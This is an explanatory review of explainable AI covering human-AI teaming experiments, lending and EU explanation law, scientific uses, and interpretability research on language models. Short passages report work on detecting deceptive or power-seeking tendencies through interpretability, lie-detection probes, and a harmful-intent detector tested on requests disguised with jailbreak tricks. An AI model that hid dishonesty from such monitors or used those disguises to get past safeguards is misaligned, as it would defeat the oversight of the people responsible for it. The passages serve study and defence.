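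*Complementary performance* means that a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. To achieve this, the radiologist would need at least 81 correct answers. She corrected four of the AI's errors but overruled eight of its right answers, so she got four fewer cases right than if she had simply copied it.

Her 76 is still better than the 75 she gets alone, so researchers who never measured the AI alone would report a success. Suppose explanations then lead her to accept almost all of the AI's answers. She now accepts 78 of the 80 right answers and corrects only one error, for a total of 79. The explanations have raised her score but made her worse at catching mistakes, and she could get 80 by accepting every answer.

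### When people and AI are equally good

Bansal and colleagues compared eight earlier studies of AI systems that explained their advice. They found none in which people using the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87.0%. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, they can improve a great deal just by agreeing with it more often.

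To remove this shortcut, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. For the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and workers had to get at least 90% right to earn an extra bonus, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

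Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest saw those plus an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases, chosen either by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when shown the AI's recommendation and confidence, while the AI alone scored 84%. Adding LIME's explanation of the recommended answer gave 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Results were similar on the other tasks, where people and AI together beat either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve scores further, even when a person had written or selected them.

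The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations of the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but they lowered it on beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people found most of the AI's mistakes there easy to spot and learned to be wary of it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an *adaptive* explanation, which gave the case for a second answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with uncertain advice less often, but they still had to find the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve.

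The mere presence of an explanation may persuade people. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which people were much more likely to agree with an AI classifier when given placebo explanations than when given none.

### What 106 experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used *Hedges' g*, which is roughly

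$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score of people with AI} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people's scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of about five points.

People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone, with an average g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The radiologist's results follow the same pattern.

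Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. When people working with AI were compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the average effect was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Showing the AI's confidence did not make a significant difference either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers "may wish to de-emphasize" both topics.

That advice goes further than the evidence supports. The results with explanations mostly come from different experiments than the results without, so differences in tasks, participants or AI systems could hide a benefit. The average also combines very different kinds of explanation. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is better evidence on this point because its groups did the same tasks with the same AI.

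Who was better at the task mattered far more than explanations did. When people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both, with an average g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the contrast with two AI systems that were both 73% accurate:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
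| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, the people who most need advice have the most trouble judging when to rely on it, and an explanation would have to make up for knowledge they lack.

Keeping a person involved can also reduce harm even when it lowers accuracy. Suppose the radiologist's four corrections were fractures the AI had missed, her eight mistakes were false alarms, and a missed fracture does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. She would have prevented five times as much harm as she caused, even though the AI alone gets more cases right. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that account for the harm from each kind of error, but many of the experiments they analysed report only overall accuracy.

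### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, including large language models, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 on average, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison, because most of the experiments did not measure how the AI did alone.

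The newer analysis partly contradicts the older one on explanations. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), which could mean that explanations from generative AI are more useful. But these gains were also larger when the AI was better than the person. Someone working with a better AI can improve by accepting more of its advice, without getting better at spotting its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report that explanations helped people and AI together outperform the better of the two working alone.

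They also describe the finding as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in ways that matter more than the explanations do. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The result is a good reason to run controlled experiments on explanations from language models, but it does not overturn the earlier findings.

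Both meta-analyses may overstate how much AI helps people. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people working without AI, which can happen when researchers publish small studies only if the results are good.

### A biased model in the hospital

Explanations should be most valuable when a model has learned something wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants used real case descriptions to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, for which the possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

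Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
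|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps had an estimated benefit of 2.3 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have undone less than two-thirds of the damage.

For patients over 80, the heatmaps could highlight areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. But a clinician would have had to notice that the model was using bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A faithful explanation can therefore leave most of the interpretation to a clinician who has little time for it.

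### Making advice cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people decide whether to check an AI's advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. Suppose, for example, that a worker earns 50 cents for each correct answer and the AI is wrong one time in five. If she checks every answer and catches every error, she earns an average of 10 cents more per answer. She will accept the advice unchecked if she needs 15 cents to make the effort worthwhile. If an explanation makes checking three times easier, she needs only 5 cents and will start to check.

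In many earlier experiments, explanations did not make the AI's answers much easier to check. Checking a written explanation of a reading-comprehension answer can take as much effort as reading the passage. If an AI explains its calorie estimate for a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, the user still has to judge every estimate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with 731 participants, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because following a suggested path is easier than finding one. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong advice. In harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted wrong advice less often when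 a correct answer paid more.

These studies show that explanations do not always make people trust an AI more. They also suggest that feature attributions so often disappoint because they don't help people check the AI's answer. A doctor who learns that blood pressure added 0.2 to a patient's risk score still cannot tell whether the score is right, whereas a lawyer whose software cites the relevant paragraph of a contract can read the paragraph. Many important decisions are more like the doctor's, because they depend on predictions about the future that nobody can check by looking at them more carefully.

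### Making people think first

Another remedy is to change when people see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think:

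- They made their own choice first and could then change it after seeing the AI's suggestion.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Together, these designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better without AI.

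People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject them. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who do not.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out a more basic problem: the designs also made people accept less of the AI's *correct* advice. If a delay led the radiologist to correct four more errors but overrule four more correct answers, she would still get 76 right. Researchers have to count both effects to judge such a design.

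### Letting software divide the work

The radiologist's task is difficult because she has to decide, case by case, whether to trust the AI. Software can sometimes make that choice for her. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, described by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, a model estimated whether it or a person was more likely to classify each image correctly. It then classified the images where its own estimated chances were better and passed the rest to people. Accuracy reached 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

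Dividing the work between people and AI does not always help. In another experiment, summaries that an AI drafted and people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries people wrote themselves scored 5.8. But in the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, measured against both people alone and whichever of people or AI did better alone. That finding is also exploratory, but if it holds up, some of the effort that goes into explaining advice might be better spent on deciding whether a person or the AI should handle each case.

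### Do the results apply to professionals?

Online workers have little reason to care about beer reviews, and most will never use the AI again, while a trained professional knows the subject and may lose her job over a bad mistake. There is some evidence that these differences matter. Online workers gained less from AI than other participants in the 2026 meta-analysis. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at recognising birds.

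But expertise has not solved the problem. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. In the pneumonia trial, the biased model misled clinicians even when they were shown heatmaps. Explanations also had no strong effect on air traffic controllers in the EU's MAHALO project.

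*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the last gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence from medicine is weaker than the number of papers suggests.

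Some results with medical advice are more positive, such as those in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, so anything that made participants trust it more would have improved their accuracy.

The objection is strongest when it concerns how long people used the system rather than how they were trained. The clinicians in the pneumonia trial judged a handful of written cases, and the neurosurgeons read 25 scans. Someone who used the same system every day for a year might learn where it tends to fail, with or without explanations, but might also stop checking its output.

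## What have explanations achieved in real use?

Explanations have helped developers find faults in their models and have given scientists ideas worth testing. Lenders and banks also need explanations because the law often requires them to give a reason for refusing credit, and because their staff have to act on a model's warnings. There is much less evidence that the people given those reasons end up better off.

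### Finding false cues

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained many neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed that such networks could look very accurate on X-rays from the same sources as their training data but do much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

Saliency maps suggested that the networks relied partly on clues to where an image came from. Besides the lungs, the maps often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left and right sides. Images of infected and uninfected people had come from different sources, so anything that revealed the source, including the style of a marker, helped a network get the right answer. When the researchers changed such features in the images, the networks' outputs changed too.

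Testing the networks on other hospitals' X-rays was enough to show that they were unfit for use. The maps also showed why they failed, so developers could see that they needed to collect both kinds of image from the same hospitals. Erasing the markers alone would not have been enough, because a network can recognise a hospital in other ways. Identifying a bad model was a real achievement, but it did not lead to a working COVID-19 test.

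LIME explanations were similarly successful in revealing that a classifier of newsgroup posts relied on message headers. In both cases, a person could recognise the false cue immediately. Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined the harder case in 2022 by training networks to depend on cues they had planted. The post hoc methods they tried were ineffective when users did not know in advance what to look for, especially for cues such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a cue that the network was not using. Attributions are therefore more useful to a developer who already suspects a particular cue, such as the markers, than to one who does not know what to look for.

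### Who uses explanations at work

Developers also seem to be the main users. Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at a range of organisations for a 2020 study and found that most explanations in use went to machine-learning engineers debugging their own models. Few reached the people the models made decisions about. More employees in other roles may see explanations now.

Engineers do not always read explanations correctly. In another study from 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two popular interpretability tools, one of them SHAP. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. A company's staff can therefore look at SHAP charts every day without understanding the model any better.

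### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the principal reasons, which they do in the refusal letter (an *adverse action notice*).

The law requires very little detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time, or how much longer would have been enough.

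Feature attributions can supply this kind of reason fairly easily, as the procedure from the Wells Fargo researchers shows. But equally defensible calculations can produce different letters. In the invented loan model, the main reason was either missed payments or income, depending on the fill-in. An applicant told about missed payments might spend a year paying every bill on time, while one told about income might look for a better-paid job.

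The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, used to give lenders more guidance on this. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons, so a lender that could not explain a model could not lawfully use it to refuse people. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form if it was not the real one.

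The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the first, and the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) lists the second among the 67 documents withdrawn. Lenders still have to state their reasons, because that duty comes from the law the circulars interpreted. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But a lender that is unsure whether its SHAP values meet the standard now has less official advice, and probably less reason to fear that the CFPB will check.

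Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, that removes the "effects test" from the regulation. That test could make a lender liable for a policy that disadvantaged a protected group even if nobody intended it. Its removal takes away one legal reason for a lender to study its model for factors that stand in for race or sex, which are among the more useful things an explanation can reveal. The main changes Cooley lists do not affect refusal letters.

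### A phone contract for €10 a month

European law requires a different kind of explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer, known as CK, who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator turned her down because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

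CK asked how the company had reached its result. The company sent her a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This was a kind of feature attribution, but it didn't help her. According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, the information even suggested that her credit was good.

An expert appointed by that court wanted the company to disclose much more, including its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The company argued that its method was a trade secret.

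The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let her give her side and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

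The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, for which Wachter and colleagues had seen little support in European law in 2017.

Feature attributions only partly meet this standard. They can show CK which of her data counted, but not how the result would have changed if the data had been different. The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful to the model. A company that explained its score with LIME would be describing a simple approximation of its model, and would have to show that the two agreed in the customer's case.

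CK's experience does little to suggest that the right to an explanation has improved outcomes. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the law by not giving CK an explanation. More than five years later, the Court of Justice ruled on what the explanation had to contain and sent the case back to Vienna. Most people would have gone to another phone company rather than pursue the case for that long. The judgment matters more for later customers, who can now cite it, but its value depends on how many of them use an explanation to correct an error or overturn a refusal.

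### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The ruling concerns fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. It applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment. People who are significantly affected by a decision in a way they consider harmful can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

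An attribution method such as SHAP could help explain a system's score, but not how people used that score in a decision. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant whom a system scored 41 out of 100. SHAP can divide the 41 points among her qualifications and experience. It cannot show whether the recruiter read her application, or whether the company lets recruiters interview anybody who scores below 50. That information can only come from the company's records, which it can keep without any explanation method.

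The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

### Searching for antibiotics

In science, an explanation can suggest something to test, and the test result holds whether or not the explanation was faithful to the model. Success is therefore easier to recognise than in lending, though it can still be hard to tell how much of it came from the explanation and how much from the model's predictions.

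In December 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues reported a search for new antibiotics. They first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection, and which harmed human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. The networks then predicted the effects of 12,076,365 other compounds.

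The model's predictions, without any explanations, narrowed 12 million compounds to a number that chemists could consider. The researchers then looked for a *rationale* for each promising compound, a small part of the molecule that the model predicted would still work as an antibiotic on its own. Compounds that shared a rationale formed a possible structural class.

Researchers tested 283 compounds as antibiotics, and the effective ones came disproportionately from the chemical classes that an AI model's explanations had suggested. One class worked against MRSA, a strain of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many antibiotics, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice.

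The rationales were useful because a class of compounds is more useful to a chemist than a single one. If one member turns out to be toxic or hard to make, she can keep the part of the molecule that seems to matter and alter the rest. A list of 283 high scores would not show her which part to keep. But chemists have long grouped molecules by structure without neural networks. To measure the value of the explanations, researchers would have to give one team the rationales and another only the scores and standard chemistry software, then count the new classes each found. The result in mice shows that the whole process can find a promising drug candidate, though such a candidate is still far from being a treatment.

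### Teaching grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) investigated whether AlphaZero had learned ideas that people lacked, and whether people could learn them.

They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which suggested that the stronger version had learned something late in its training. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse one. They then looked for a concept in the network's internal activity, in the form of a list of weights $v$ that gives a higher total for the preferred line:

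$$v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \quad \text{at each step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same step of the worse line. In a hypothetical network with two units, activity of (0.9, 0.2) in the preferred line and (0.3, 0.2) in the worse line would give weights of (1, 0), because only the first unit's activity differs between the lines. The method favours having few non-zero weights, to leave out anything irrelevant.

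Most of the concepts found this way were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions showing the concept, then tested whether that earlier version could learn the concept from examples. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then compared how well each remaining concept could be rebuilt from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

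Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. After a first round, the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

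| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept involved improving the position of one's own pieces while provoking weaknesses in the opponent's position. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposed the opposing king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

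Every player improved, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Results got better on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. With gains and losses spread this way, the standard error across 13 concepts should be at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still real, but its size is much less certain. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

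It is also unclear what the players learned. They may have picked up the particular concepts, or they may only have realised that strange-looking moves were likely to be right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think it is less likely with players this experienced. A comparison group could have settled the matter, but the grandmaster study didn't have one. The experiments on the earlier version of AlphaZero did, and copies that studied examples of a concept learned much more than copies that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games.

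Comparing these grandmasters with others who studied random difficult positions would also separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Any strong chess program can show a player the best line in a difficult position, and grandmasters already train with such programs. The study of AlphaZero's internals added a selection of positions that illustrate the same concept. The players received no description of the concepts, and the researchers say their own descriptions may not fully capture them. If grandmasters who studied random positions improved just as much, the improvement would be due to seeing AlphaZero's moves rather than to how the positions were chosen. Whatever the result, the study measured agreement with AlphaZero on a few dozen puzzles, so it does not show that anyone went on to win more games.

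### Explanations inside banks

Banks also use explanations to help their own staff, such as analysts who look for money mules (people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts). *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that flags suspicious accounts, uses SHAP to calculate which features led to each flag, and has a language model turn the numbers into a written explanation for the analyst.

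The paper calls SHAP the "de facto standard" for explaining individual outputs, which suggests that it has been widely adopted. But the paper also says this has helped little, because SHAP's usual charts take some knowledge of statistics to read and slow down analysts who may have hundreds of alerts to get through in a day. Kaur and colleagues similarly found that data scientists misread the charts even though they knew statistics.

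A written explanation is easier to read, but the language model can introduce errors when writing it. Suppose SHAP shows that an account's age and a run of small incoming payments triggered an alert. The language model might write that the customer "opened the account recently to receive stolen funds", which turns two correlations into an accusation. An analyst with 300 alerts to clear may accept such a clear sentence without checking it.

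The system has run on real anti-money-laundering work, which is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. To show that the explanations improved the work, a bank would have to give some analysts alerts with explanations and others alerts without them, then compare how many money mules each group caught, how many innocent customers it reported and how long it took. Speed alone would be a misleading measure, because the bank would be worse off if analysts saved time by agreeing with the model more often.

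Banks have also begun to study the internals of the language models they use. Tatsat and Shater, who both work at Barclays, proposed applying mechanistic interpretability to financial tasks such as detecting fraud, judging the sentiment of financial text and reducing bias (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2025). As far as they knew, nobody had done this in finance before, and they acknowledged that the approach was "not yet widely adopted". In October 2026 they discussed a method for monitoring AI using this approach on a podcast (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, 2026).

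Using explanations to monitor a model would be more demanding than using them to write letters to applicants, because a bank would rely on them to catch errors nobody had noticed. Their value would depend on how many real errors they caught that a simpler check of the model's answers would have missed, and on how many false alarms they raised.

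## How far can researchers explain large language models?

Researchers can identify some of the concepts a language model represents and trace how it answers some simple questions. They cannot yet reliably find out what is wrong with a model by looking inside it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

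Amodei compared the aim to a brain scan that would probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness that lets users bypass its safeguards. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reported the 2027 goal, but Amodei more cautiously expected interpretability to reliably diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

The goal is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of a model's faults. A method that finds nine may have found most of them or hardly any. Researchers therefore tend to plant a fault and see whether a method finds it, or compare the method with a simpler alternative on a practical task.

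### Why single neurons are hard to read

In networks that recognise images, some neurons have an obvious meaning. Amodei describes one that detects cars using the activity of neurons that detect wheels in the area below. Anthropic's researchers looked for similar neurons in language models and found a few, but most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

The reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many of them. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts. It represents a dog as (1, 0), a tax as (0, 1) and a bridge as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for dogs and bridges, and the second for taxes and bridges, so neither neuron stands for one thing. Somebody who knew the three patterns could still tell which concept the network was representing.

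### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such patterns without labels from the researcher. The researcher runs the language model on a large amount of text, records its activity $x$ at one layer, and trains a second network on the recordings. This network has two parts:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The *encoder* turns the activity into a long list $f$ of feature strengths, with ReLU setting any negative value to zero. The *decoder* tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up one pattern per feature, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise

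$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Some versions count the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

Suppose the activity in the two-neuron network is (0.7, 0.7), and the SAE has learned the three patterns. It could rebuild this activity perfectly from "bridge" at strength 1, or from "dog" and "tax" at strength 0.7 each. The penalty is 1 for the first description and 1.4 for the second, so training favours "bridge". But a sentence about paying tax on a dog could have produced the same activity, and the SAE would then wrongly activate "bridge". The method depends on the assumption that only a few concepts are active at once.

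An SAE only numbers its features, so researchers name them by looking at the texts that activate each one most, or by asking a language model to do so. Anthropic used this approach to find and label over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

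Researchers can test a description of a feature by giving it to a language model and asking the model to predict how active the feature will be on new texts. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the feature's real activity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, warned in 2025 that averaging these scores over all features can mislead. Suppose an SAE has 100 features. Ninety score 0.8 and are each active on 1% of words, while the other ten score 0.1 and are each active on half of all words. The plain average is 0.73. Weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to about 0.21, because the ten low-scoring features account for most of the activity.

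### Probes and interventions

To build a probe, like those in the lie-detection contest, a researcher first chooses a concept, then trains a classifier on the model's activity for examples with and without it. This takes far less computation than training an SAE, and it usually works well for the chosen concept. But a probe for dishonesty can't reveal other concepts, such as bridges, whereas an SAE might find one that nobody thought to look for.

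Both methods find correlations. A probe may detect information in the model that doesn't affect its answer, just as a doctor could guess a patient's age from an X-ray without using it in the diagnosis. To find out whether a pattern affects the answer, researchers have to change the pattern and see what the model does.

The crudest change is to amplify a pattern. Anthropic amplified a pattern associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in one version of its model, which then mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This showed that the pattern could affect the model's output, but not what it does at normal strength. Researchers can also remove a pattern. If a behaviour then disappears, the pattern may have caused it, or the removal may have damaged something else that the behaviour needed.

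Replacing one pattern with another is a better test, because researchers can predict a specific new answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, gives an example. The researchers asked Claude to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They found that a pattern for "spider" was present inside the model before it answered "8", although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6", the number of legs on an ant. Random damage would be unlikely to produce that answer.

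### Tracing a computation

Anthropic's researchers have also tried to follow whole chains of features, which they call *circuits*. Amodei describes one for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin. Another circuit showed that the model selects a rhyming word before writing the line that leads up to it.

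These explanations are stronger than those most feature attributions provide. An attribution could show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but it would not include Texas, the step that connects them. The tracing also yields a prediction that researchers can test by intervening on the model.

So far the method works best on questions whose intermediate steps a person could guess. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and that a model probably contained millions. The diagrams are made of features found by methods like the SAE, so if the SAE has missed a concept or merged two, the diagram will leave out a step or mislabel it.

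### A practical test at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues stopped asking whether SAE features looked sensible and tested whether they were useful. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something.

They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' messages to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. The training data had 4,046 messages. Some were harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contained. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 messages from different sources, with disguises and innocent variations that were not in the training data.

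A probe that used all of the model's activity at one layer scored a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar messages. Detectors based on SAE features did worse:

- A detector that used the single best feature could not even fit the training data.
- A detector that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of message but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap to the ordinary probe.

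The researchers had expected the opposite on unfamiliar messages, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have had less opportunity to learn irrelevant details of the training data. They also trained a probe on the activity as rebuilt by the SAE. On unfamiliar messages, it scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the original activity, or 0.039 lower with the SAE trained on chats. The SAE had therefore lost some of the information about harmful intent before the detector received its features.

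SAEs did help reveal false cues in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless messages responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set didn't. The team removed this and other false cues before comparing the methods. They acknowledge that this also helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks.

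Nobody knows exactly why the SAEs fell short. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn the right ones. Either problem would make it hard to read a model's intentions from a list of features. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

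The successful probe, like the detectors in the lie-detection contest, can flag a message without explaining how the model processed it. That may be enough for a company that only wants to block dangerous messages.

### What simple methods score

Benchmarks for SAEs mostly measure two things. The first is how well an SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity preserves the information the model uses. Researchers replace the activity with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. The second is whether a few features carry a recognisable concept, which researchers test by training a classifier on, for example, the five most useful features. SAEBench, a popular collection of such tests, also includes practical tasks, such as making a model forget selected knowledge.

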